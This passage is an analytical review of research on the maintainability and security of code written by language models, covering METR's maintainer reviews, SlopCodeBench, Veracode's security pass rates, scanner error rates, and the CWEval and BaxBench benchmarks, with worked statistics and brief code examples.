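Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, studied patches for real projects rather than short programs. They gave 300 SWE-bench tasks to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-Reasoner and compared the results on the 17 tasks that all three solved. They checked maintainability and security with CodeQL, the analysis tool that missed most of the weaknesses in Copilot's code.

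In a revised version of the paper, GPT-4o's patches have 423 maintainability findings of the mildest class, compared with 30 for the human patches. A single task from the Python project xarray accounts for 386 of the 425 findings in GPT-4o's task-by-task results. The other two models had 386 and 392 findings on the same task. Most of the findings in generated patches concern modules that import each other in a circle, so the high count probably reflects how xarray is organised more than how any of the models writes code. For all three models, the median was 2 findings per patch.

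Sun and colleagues then asked each model to revise its working patches for one quality at a time: maintainability, security, speed or memory use. The revisions often broke the patch. After the security prompt, only two of GPT-4o's 17 patches still worked. Some revisions also worsened the quality they were meant to improve. When Claude Sonnet 4 revised one patch to Django, a web framework, for maintainability, the patch's maintainability findings rose from 3 to 44 and it gained two security findings. Of the Claude patches that still worked after the maintainability prompt, one improved, two got worse and thirteen stayed the same.

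The apparent trade-off between speed and memory could be due to a difference in test conditions. After the speed prompt, all ten of GPT-4o's working patches ran faster and used more memory. One went from 5.64 to 3.65 seconds and from 21 to 177 megabytes. But the version of that patch revised for maintainability also took 3.65 seconds, and all ten speed-optimised patches used between 168 and 223 megabytes even though they fixed unrelated bugs. Sun and colleagues did not record what else the computer was running.

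They also held two workshops with practitioners from seven organisations, who cared most about maintainability, especially in large codebases with parts that were 10 to 15 years old. By contrast, security was the most frequent topic in the 109 papers that Sun and colleagues reviewed, at 33.6%, compared with 17.2% for maintainability. The practitioners found small pieces of generated code generally acceptable but larger systems hard to read, and they were dissatisfied with existing measures of maintainability.

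### Whether maintainers would accept the code

An open-source project's maintainers decide which changes to merge into it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and had them review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

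They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. For example, if maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

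Not all of these rejections concern maintainability. The maintainers could also object that a patch didn't fix the problem or that it broke other code, which the tests should have caught. The comparison with human developers is uneven too, because they usually revise a patch after feedback, while each model had one attempt. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. The newest model it tested is more than a year old.

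The test score didn't reflect some differences between models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would accept barely rose, but many more patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. The improvement from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. METR also found that maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result is uncertain. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

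METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) compared the quality of passing and failing patches directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none ready to merge. Formatting and similar faults were about as common in the patches that passed (75%) as in those that failed (73%). Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code, affected 50% of the passing patches and 64% of the failing ones. Only four of the reviewed patches had passed, so these percentages are very rough. METR estimated that those four would need another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had taken on a typical task in the study.

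### What happens when agents keep changing the same code

Poor structure may do no harm until someone has to change the program. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore has coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands by themselves, repeatedly extend their own programs. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, and later stages add other programming languages, pattern matching and automatic fixes. The agent never sees the tests, and it sees each stage's requirements only when it reaches that stage.

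Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. To calculate it, they give each function a mass,

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

and divide the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10 by the total. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and four functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 5. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160 and each small one has 5 × 4 = 20, so erosion is 160/240, or 0.67.

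That is close to the agents' average of 0.68. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to a program's main function until it had grown from 38 lines to 240 and its complexity had increased sevenfold.

| | Stages passing all tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
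| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 473 human projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Of the 15 models tested, GPT-5.5 has the highest score and the cleanest code. But GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 solved the same share of stages with very different code. In the published figures, the share of stages solved correlates with erosion at r = −0.47 and with verbosity at r = −0.44. Neither correlation is statistically significant, since with 15 models r needs an absolute value of at least 0.51. The correlation with erosion depends almost entirely on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and without them it is about +0.10.

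The human figures come from public Python projects of all sizes, not from people solving the same problems. Only 18 of the 473 projects are more verbose than the average agent program, so the agents' code is unusual, but this doesn't show that a person would have done better on these tasks. A stage of the benchmark also doesn't correspond to the same amount of work as the interval between two versions of a human project, so the finding that agents' code erodes five times as fast is hard to interpret.

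When Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that lists wasteful habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, but it also solved 18 stages instead of 29 (9.2% instead of 14.8%). GPT-5.3 Codex's erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42 with no change in the share of stages solved, so making code cleaner doesn't always make it less correct. In most cases the code started out cleaner but still decayed from one stage to the next.

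Two other studies tested whether agents' code is harder to build on. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the bodies of some functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them. If the rewritten code passed the existing tests, the agent then had to resolve an issue, once starting from its own code and once from the original human code. Across 16 comparisons (four models on four benchmarks), the agent did worse with its own code in 12, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro.

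Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, also found a drop but traced it to a different cause. They arranged 300 real changes from 50 Python projects into sequences of three, and had agents attempt the second and third changes both on top of the developers' earlier work and on top of their own. Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. But in two-thirds of those cases, the code they started from already failed tests from an earlier step. When it passed all of those tests and the next task still needed doing, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', although the 95% interval (−0.5 to +6.1) includes zero.

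These results conflict, since Patel and colleagues also required the agents' code to pass the existing tests and still found a disadvantage. The projects in Pan and colleagues' study are small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and three changes may be too few for bad structure to matter. It may also be that in both studies untidy structure hindered the next agent less than faulty or altered behaviour did, which would explain both results. Patel and colleagues found that the clearest signs of cases where only the human code led to success were differences in how the agent's code checked its inputs and handled errors, which change what a program does in situations that the existing tests don't cover. Untidy structure may matter more to human readers, but neither study tested them.

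### Whether static findings match reviewers' objections

A direct test would be to run SonarQube or Pylint on the patches that METR's maintainers reviewed and check whether the rejected ones had more findings. METR didn't report such a test, and Huang and colleagues leave the comparison with developers' judgements to future work.

The indirect evidence suggests that static analysis partly matches reviewers' judgement. A tool can detect the formatting faults that METR found in most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches, and can flag missing function descriptions, but it can't easily detect that a patch fails to fix the reported problem or ignores the project's conventions. Patel and colleagues analysed cyclomatic complexity and other common static measures and found that most didn't explain why agents did worse on agent-written code. Huang and colleagues justify using SonarQube by citing a 2020 study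 by Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi, which found that some of the issues the tool flags have a significant but small effect on later faults and changes.

Static findings and maintainers' judgements agree about GPT-5. METR's maintainers judged its code quality to be clearly worse than that of Anthropic's models, and in Sonar's Java tests its code had more findings than Claude Sonnet 4's, both in total and per line. For later models, the comparison again depends on whether problems are counted in total or per line. Sonar found more problems in GPT-5.5's code than in Claude Opus 4.7's, but fewer per line. GPT-5.5 also scores better on *SlopCodeBench*, but both of that benchmark's measures are proportions too, so they don't reflect how much code a reviewer has to read. METR's maintainers reviewed neither model, so their judgements don't show which one writes code that people would rather maintain.

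## Security pass rates measured by static analysis

Contest problems give a model almost no chance to write a vulnerability, so security tests need tasks where it could write one. Testers usually give the model an incomplete function that it can complete securely or insecurely, and describe what the missing code should do without mentioning security. A static analysis tool then scans the completed function for one particular weakness. The security pass rate is the share of tasks on which the tool doesn't find that weakness.

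The best-known series of such tests began in July 2025 with Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025). Veracode sells scanners, so it benefits when customers distrust generated code. The average pass rate stayed near 55% for a year, and Veracode concluded that gains in general ability don't automatically carry over to security. The series is weak evidence for that conclusion because Veracode doesn't test whether the code works. In October 2026 the average rose to 62%. Among the few models that also have a published functional score, security pass rates seem, if anything, to rise with functional scores.

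### Eighty functions with a gap

One of Veracode's examples is a Python function that should fetch a user's record from a database. The function has a comment where the query should be, with instructions to get all columns of the row with the given user ID. A model passes if it sends the ID separately from the SQL command, and fails if it inserts the ID into the command, as `find_user` does with the name.

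Veracode tests for four weaknesses: SQL injection, log injection, weak cryptography and cross-site scripting. Weak cryptography means using an encryption method that attackers can break. In cross-site scripting, a web page includes an attacker's text without neutralising it, and the text runs as a program in another visitor's browser. Veracode uses five tasks for each weakness in each of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python), for a total of 80 tasks.

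The prompt contains only the unfinished function and an instruction to complete it. Veracode excluded other code because a model would probably imitate any database queries in it. It also excluded weaknesses that a model can't avoid without knowing the application. For example, only the developers know which files a user should be able to open. The scores therefore measure a model's default behaviour, without the harness or human review that might catch a mistake.

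### Why so many models score about 50%

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, breaks down the results in several ways:

| Group | Average security pass rate |
|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% |
| Python | 63% |
| C# | 58% |
| JavaScript | 57% |
| Java | 30% |
| Models with over 100 billion parameters | 53% |
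| Models with 20 to 100 billion | 51% |
| Models with under 20 billion | 51% |
| Reasoning models | 56% |
| Other models | 51% |
| General-purpose models | 52% |
| Models specialised for coding | 51% |

Each weakness accounts for 20 of the 80 tasks. A model that always avoided SQL injection and weak cryptography but never avoided the other two weaknesses would score 50%. Six of the 11 models tested in July scored between 50% and 53%, and most of them probably come close to this pattern.

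The overall average therefore depends heavily on which weaknesses Veracode chose. If the log injection tasks had been SQL injection tasks, the mean of the four averages by weakness would be 67% instead of 49%, even with the same models. Much ordinary code involves none of the four weaknesses, so Veracode isn't justified in applying its failure rate to all AI-written code, which it estimates is half of what teams using these tools produce. The results by weakness are more useful. A team whose application writes user input to log files should expect almost any model to do this insecurely unless someone asks it to do it securely. Veracode attributes the difference between weaknesses to the need to know where data came from, which a model can't always tell from one function.

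Java has by far the lowest average pass rate. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) suggests this is because models learned from old Java code that predates modern security practices. In *Security and Quality in LLM-Generated Code*, Kharma, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave models 200 tasks in Python, Java, C and C++ and also found that security varied by language. Many of the models didn't use the security features of newer Java versions.

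The averages by model type are harder to interpret because Veracode didn't match the groups for age. Reasoning models are newer on average, which may partly explain their lead of five or six points. The one-point gap between coding-specialised and general models is too small to matter.

### From 55% to 62%

| Edition | Models | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | over 100 | 55% | – |
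| October 2025 | 20 listed | 56.6% | GPT-5 Mini, 72% |
| Spring 2026 | over 150 to date | 55% | – |
| July 2026 | 11 new | 56.3% | GPT-5.5, 68% |
| October 2026 | 18 | 62.1% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, 73% |

The averages for October 2025 and July 2026 are the means of the published scores. They come from different sets of models, so a change between editions doesn't mean that any particular model improved.

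The two scores of 73% are only one point above the 72% that GPT-5 Mini scored a year earlier, a difference of less than one task, since each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 points. Veracode (2026) announced 73% as a record and gave the previous high as 68%, although Veracode (2025) had called GPT-5 Mini's 72% the highest score to date. The main change is that more models now score well, though the weakest of the 18 still score 44% to 50%.

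The October figures also seem to contradict each other. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, confirmed that the 18 scores average 62.1%, but found that the pass rates for the four weaknesses average only 50.4% and those for the four languages 52.9%. The pass rate for cross-site scripting rose from 15% to 18% and the other three barely moved, which can't explain a gain of six points. Vonk found no explanation in Veracode's announcement.

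The July report has the same mismatch, but its cause is easier to see. The 56% is the average of the 11 new models, although Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) page describes it as the average of more than 100. Every model in the series is either general-purpose or specialised for coding, and those groups average 52% and 51%, so the average for the whole series must lie between those figures. The breakdowns evidently pool all the models Veracode has tested since the series began.

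If the October breakdowns do the same, it is possible to work out roughly how the 18 new models did. Veracode had tested over 150 models by the spring and added 11 in July, which makes about 161. For cross-site scripting, the new models' pass rate x then has to satisfy

(161 × 15.36 + 18x) / 179 = 18

which gives x ≈ 42. The same calculation for each weakness gives:

| Weakness | Pooled average, July | Pooled average, October | Implied average of the 18 new models |
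|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86.71% | 87.4% | 94% |
| SQL injection | 82.51% | 83.7% | 94% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15.36% | 18% | 42% |
| Log injection | 12.43% | 12.6% | 14% |

The implied figures have a mean of 61%, and the same calculation from the language averages gives 62%. Both are close to the published 62.1%, so pooling probably explains the mismatch. The cross-site scripting figure is approximate because the published 18% is rounded and the number of earlier models is uncertain. If there were 120 earlier models instead of 161, the figure would be about 36%.

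On this reading, the latest models have improved far more than the breakdowns suggest. They rarely make the two mistakes that older models already tended to avoid. They avoid cross-site scripting more than twice as often as older models did, but they are barely better at avoiding log injection.

### Whether the scores rise with functional ability

Veracode compares models' security scores with their syntax scores, which measure the share of programs that compile. Models now score almost perfectly on syntax but not on security, and Veracode treats this as evidence that functional correctness is a poor guide to security. However, a program can compile and still do the wrong thing, so syntax scores don't measure functional correctness. They also vary too little to show whether models that are better at coding are better at security. In July, ten of the 11 models scored 100% for syntax and the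 other scored 99%.

Veracode acknowledges that it doesn't check whether the code works. This could inflate a model's security pass rate, because a function that never runs the database query can't be open to SQL injection. Veracode inspected a small sample by hand and found such cases extremely rare.

A better test is to compare the security scores with functional scores for the same models. Sonar's Java tests provide functional pass rates for five of them:

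| Model | Functional pass rate | Security pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.9% | 62% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 81.96% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.66% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.04% | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.46% | 51% |

*Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) is the source of the security score for Claude Opus 4.8. The correlation is +0.76, below the 0.88 needed for statistical significance with five models. It also depends on a guess about which reasoning setting Veracode used for GPT-5, because Veracode's list doesn't include it. With Sonar's figure for minimal reasoning (75.37%), r falls to +0.36. *SlopCodeBench*, where agents extend their own programs, provides three more pairs of scores. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6 finish in that order on both tests, with security pass rates of 68%, 62% and 57%. These comparisons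 are far too small to establish a positive correlation, but they don't support the idea that coding scores and security pass rates are unrelated.

Scores have not risen steadily across successive models from the same company. Anthropic's scores on Veracode's tasks were flat for a long time, even though Sonnet 4 beat its predecessor on Sonar's functional tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet both scored 51%, Sonnet 4 scored 53%, Opus 4.1 scored 49% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 50%. Opus 4.8 then scored 62% and Opus 5.5 scored 73%. OpenAI's scores rose, fell and rose again. GPT-4.1 scored 59% and GPT-5 scored 70%, but Veracode found GPT-5.1 and 5.2 no better than GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5 then reached 68% and GPT-6-Sol reached 73%. Both companies' scores have risen over the long term, but a buyer couldn't have relied on any single upgrade to bring an improvement.

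Models released together are also worth comparing, since they differ less in age and training. In October 2025 the larger model scored higher in several pairs:

| Larger model | Score | Smaller model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 65% | gpt-oss-20b | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | GPT-4.1 Nano | 52% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 50% | Qwen3 Coder 30B | 50% |
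| GPT-5 | 70% | GPT-5 Mini | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% |

The larger model scored 7 or 8 points higher in three comparisons, and the smaller model scored 2 or 3 points higher in two. So size seems to matter more within a family than the averages across all models suggest, though not in every family. Reasoning may matter more than size. GPT-5 scored 70%, while GPT-5-chat, a version without reasoning that OpenAI released on the same day, scored 52%. But a higher reasoning setting didn't help o4 Mini, which scored 59% at both settings.

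These scores are imprecise. If the 80 tasks were a random sample, a score of 55% would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Comparisons between two models are more precise when both attempt the same tasks, but a gap of 8 points is still only about six functions.

### False alarms and missed flaws

False positives, where the scanner flags safe code, make a model look less secure than it is, while false negatives, where the scanner misses a flaw, make it look more secure.

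Static analysis can report a vulnerability in code that is safe from it. For example, a function might reject any user name that contains a line break before writing the name to a log, so an attacker can't use a line break to forge a log entry. A scanner that traces data from the input to the log but doesn't account for the check may still report log injection. Veracode says its scanner is good at following data from one function to another but is not "path sensitive", meaning that it doesn't analyse each possible route through the code separately. Veracode chose weaknesses that it believes the scanner detects very accurately, and relied on that accuracy instead of reviewing the results by hand.

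The effect on a score is easy to calculate. Let v be the share of programs that are truly vulnerable, d the share of those that the scanner detects, and f the share of safe programs that it flags by mistake. Then

share flagged = v × d + (1 − v) × f

Suppose 20% of model A's programs are vulnerable and 30% of model B's. If the scanner flags 80% of vulnerable programs (d = 0.8) and 5% of safe ones (f = 0.05), it flags 20% of A's programs and 27.5% of B's. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, but A is still ahead. When the error rates are the same for both models, a scanner that flags vulnerable programs more often than safe ones always keeps the models in the right order.

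The models' order can change if the scanner makes errors more often on one model's code. If A often writes its own input checks, which work but which the scanner doesn't recognise, f might rise to 0.25 for A alone. The scanner would then flag 36% of A's programs, and A would look worse than B. This could happen to a capable model because it solves problems in less familiar ways. Nobody can rule it out from the pass rates alone.

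Few of these studies measure their scanner's errors. An early exception is *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2023), Meta's test of its own Llama models and OpenAI's. Bhatt and colleagues checked a sample of completions by hand and found that 96% of the code their scanner flagged was insecure, but that it caught only 79% of the insecure code. The scanner flagged 30% of the models' suggestions on average. If those error rates hold throughout, the true share of insecure suggestions was 0.30 × 0.96 / 0.79, or about 36%.

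CyberSecEval also claims that models with greater coding ability suggest insecure code more often. This was true of the seven models it tested, the best of which was GPT-4, but all seven are long out of date, and later tests don't show the same pattern.

### Two other tests from 2026

In *Trusted Vibing Benchmark*, Grealy, Pulipaka and colleagues (2026) at the security company Armis had 17 models build small features, such as a login system or a file upload. Newer and more expensive models generally did better. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced a serious vulnerability in 12 of 31 tasks (38.71%). It had 39 flaws of all kinds, compared with 77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had 64 and 63, close to half as many as Sonnet 4.5. However, GPT-5.1 Codex did best among OpenAI's models, ahead of two of its successors, and some very cheap open models beat expensive ones.

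Armis scanned the code with its own AI-based product and recommends tools of that kind as the remedy. Grealy and colleagues argue that using a competitor's scanner would have been a conflict of interest, but using Armis's own product makes the results hard for outsiders to check. The total counts also include some minor findings. For example, all 17 models left debugging code in place in one task, which Armis considers normal during development.

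Flood (2026) reached nearly the opposite result in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, a study for IOActive, a consultancy that sells security testing. Flood gave 730 prompts in 27 languages to 23 models and four set-ups of coding applications, and scored the code with automated detectors. A secure program earned two points, a partly protected one earned one, and a vulnerable one none. The 23 models used without an application all scored between 54.1% and 62.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, scored 57.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (55.9%) and Sonnet 4.5 (55.1%). Opus 4.6, the newer of the two Claude models, scored only 0.8 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.5 here, but had about half as many flaws in Armis's test.

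Flood's ranking of the models is fragile. In a separate test, Flood ran 20 of them five times each at a high randomness setting. The best and worst runs of the same model differed by 6.65 points on average, which is most of the 8.7-point spread in the main ranking. The order also changed. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini took the top three places (77%, 76.2% and 74.6%), GPT-3.5 Turbo came second to last (64.2%), and DeepSeek Coder 33B fell from fifth place in the main ranking to last. Newer models therefore did better against older ones in the repeated test than Flood's conclusion suggests. The report also contains conflicting figures, including three different overall averages (58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8%), of which only the last matches the published scores.

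The application around the model affected the score more than the choice of model did. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% by itself, 78.7% in OpenAI's Codex app, and 83.8% when Flood also added security instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 55.9% to 63.4% in Claude Code.

StarCoder2, a small open model from 2024 that is far behind the current leaders at programming, has the highest score of the models tested without an application, at 62.8%. It may protect its code unusually well, or it may write simpler code that leaves out the risky parts of the task. Flood's detectors score the protections in the code, not whether it does what the prompt asked, so the result is consistent with either explanation.

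## Benchmarks that test function and security on the same task

Testers can check whether a model like StarCoder2 writes secure code or just leaves out the risky part. They run two sets of tests on the same program, one for what it should do and one for what an attacker would try. On two benchmarks built this way, CWEval and BaxBench, models that solved more tasks also tended to have a larger share of secure programs among the ones that worked. On a third, DualGauge, so few programs passed both sets that the ranking of models is not very informative.

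### One task from prompt to verdict

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 119 tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 types of weakness. The prompts are meant to imitate a user who gives no thought to security, so they never mention it.

One task asks for a function that receives a web address and a trusted domain, such as example.com. If the address belongs to the domain, the function should return it. Otherwise it should return the domain's home page. A website could use such a function to decide where to send a visitor next. A model might write this:

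```python
def get_target_for_redirect(target, domain):
    host = urlparse(target).netloc
    if host.endswith(domain):
        return target
    return "https://" + domain
```

The functional test supplies `https://music.example.com/player` and expects the same address back. The function passes, because the host, `music.example.com`, ends in `example.com`.

The first security test supplies `https://attack-example.com`, a different domain that an attacker could register. This domain also ends in `example.com`, so the function returns the URL, and a link to the trusted site could lead visitors to a fake one. The second security test supplies `https://attack.com/example.com`. Its host is `attack.com`, so the function correctly returns the home page. The function passes the functional test but only one of the two security tests, so CWEval counts it as working but insecure. The fix is to require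 either the exact domain or a dot before it: `host == domain or host.endswith("." + domain)`.

A function that always returned `https://example.com` would pass both security tests but fail the functional test, so it would get no credit on CWEval. To make sure a secure answer exists, Peng and colleagues wrote a secure and an insecure solution for every task and checked that only the secure one passes all the tests.

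Running the code also catches mistakes that people miss when they read it. One version of the redirect function printed by Peng and colleagues accepts `https://attack-example.com`, so the scanner CodeQL was right to flag it. Peng and colleagues present that version as secure code that CodeQL wrongly flags.

### Two rates, and the bias in each

If a model writes one solution for each of N tasks, then

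F = (solutions that pass all functional tests) / N

J = (solutions that pass all functional tests and all security tests) / N

F is the functional pass rate, and J is the percentage of all solutions that both work and are secure. Dividing J by F gives the share of working solutions that are secure. If 60 out of 100 solutions work and 30 of those are also secure, F is 60%, J is 30% and J/F is 50%.

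J measures how often a model delivers usable code, but it is a biased measure of skill in security. Every solution that counts towards J also counts towards F, so J can never exceed F. If exactly half of every model's working code were secure, J would be half of F for every model and the correlation between them would be 1, even though no model would be better at security than another.

J/F avoids this problem but compares the models on different tasks, because a stronger model also solves harder ones. For example, two models with equal skill in security might each attempt 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. When either model solves a task, its code is secure 80% of the time if the task is easy but only 30% if it is hard, because a hard task offers more chances to make a security mistake.

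| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks solved | 40 | 50 |
| Hard tasks solved | 10 | 40 |
| Functional pass rate, F | 50% | 90% |
| Working and secure solutions | 32 + 3 = 35 | 40 + 12 = 52 |
| Secure-and-working rate, J | 35% | 52% |
| Secure share of working code, J/F | 70% | 58% |

Going by J, model B looks better at security. Going by J/F, model A does. Both impressions are wrong.

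A fair comparison uses only the tasks both models solved. If B solved everything that A did, those are 40 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, and each model's solutions are secure on 35 of the 50.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports J/F for several runs of BaxBench, but only as a descriptive figure, because the sets of working programs differ. In one run, 17 of 26 working programs were secure (65%), and in another, with a different set-up, 16 of 19 were (84%). J/F was much higher in the second run, even though that run produced one fewer secure, working program.

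Restricting the comparison to tasks that all the models solved may leave few tasks. Snorkel AI (2026) found that the three top models it tested each produced what it calls a "tasteful" solution to 33 tasks, but only 13 tasks were common to all three. With 13 shared tasks, even a lopsided result could be luck. If, of two models, only the first wrote secure code on six tasks and only the second did on one, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The shared tasks also tend to be the easier ones, so the comparison doesn't measure how secure the stronger model's code is on tasks that only it can solve.

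### Results from CWEval and BaxBench

The published figures for CWEval and BaxBench cover all tasks, so both J and J/F are biased. The biases usually run in opposite directions, because J favours the stronger model while J/F favours the weaker one if harder tasks are harder to secure. If both measures rise with F, bias is less likely to explain the result.

Peng and colleagues tested nine models, drawing 100 solutions per task from each:

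| CWEval | F | J | Place on J | J/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 50.2% | 1 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 46.7% | 2 | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4% | 44.5% | 3 | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 73.8% | 43.2% | 4 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.8% | 39.6% | 5 | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 35.3% | 8 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.3% | 36.2% | 7 | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.0% | 38.1% | 6 | 55% |
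| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6% | 26.5% | 9 | 50% |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. For each model, take d, the difference between its places in the two orders. With n models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

The rank correlation ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On CWEval, the rankings by F and J differ only in that Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap positions, each moving two places. The squared rank differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/720, or 0.93. The correlation between F and J/F is 0.83. Both values are above the 0.70 needed for statistical significance with nine models.

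The two Gemini models are the exception. Pro, the larger one, solved slightly fewer tasks than Flash but solved more of them securely, so a buyer who looked only at F would have picked the less secure model.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on building backends, the part of a web application that runs on the server, rather than single functions. Its 392 tasks combine each of 28 scenarios with each of 14 programming frameworks in six languages. In one scenario the model builds a calculator. A functional test sends `3 + 4 - 2` and checks that the answer is 5. A program that passes the input to Python's `eval` command gets this right, but `eval` will also run any other Python code that a visitor sends. One attack sends a command instead of a sum, and another tries to exhaust the server by making it compute an enormous power. Some tests check what the program leaves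 behind, such as unprotected passwords in its database.

| BaxBench | F | J | Place on J | J/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 62% | 31% | 4 | 50% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 61% | 37% | 1 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 35% | 2 | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 34% | 3 | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 22% | 5 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 19% | 6 | 48% |
| Codestral | 28% | 14% | 7 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 25% | 12% | 8 | 48% |
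| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 9% | 9= | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20% | 9% | 9= | 45% |

An eleventh model, the small Qwen2.5 7B, finished last. For the ten in the table, ρ is 0.92 between F and J and about 0.8 between F and J/F, with tied models given the average of their ranks. Both values exceed 0.65, the threshold for ten models. But most of the agreement comes from the wide gap between strong and weak models. Among the top models, which a buyer would choose from, the one with the highest F came fourth on J.

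J/F rises with F on both benchmarks, so up to early 2025 the models that were better at coding seem to have been better at security too. Even so, the best models on each benchmark left more than a third of their working solutions open to attack. The evidence for the trend is limited, because both sets of models are small and old, and they overlap. BaxBench's 392 tasks are also less varied than their number suggests, since a trap in one scenario is present in all 14 frameworks.

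### How the score depends on the attacks

A successful attack shows that a program is insecure, but a program that withstands an attack may still be vulnerable to a better one. J is therefore an upper limit that falls when testers try harder.

von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, measured how far it falls. They built a system in which GPT-5 writes the tests and attacks, then ran the new attacks on solutions to the original BaxBench tasks. The new attacks flagged more than twice as many solutions as insecure. They weren't merely trigger-happy, since von Arx and colleagues inspected all 71 by hand and found only one faulty. In 11 of the 28 scenarios they tested for the same weakness as the originals but more thoroughly, for example by trying more routes of attack. They also had a blind spot, as they mostly didn't look for passwords stored as plain text.

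The check also turned up two wrong functional tests and two ambiguous task descriptions in BaxBench. Attacks that exhaust a server's resources were often unfair in both versions, because the tasks didn't specify how much traffic the program had to handle. Von Arx and colleagues left these attacks out of their main results, so their BaxBench scores aren't comparable with those in the table above.

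They then generated 40 new scenarios at three levels of difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best results:

| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | F | J | J/F | Types of weakness per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 81% | 60% | 74% | 3.3 |
| New, easy | 81% | 36% | 44% | 1.6 |
| New, medium | 84% | 40% | 48% | 2.7 |
| New, hard | 83% | 25% | 30% | 3.5 |

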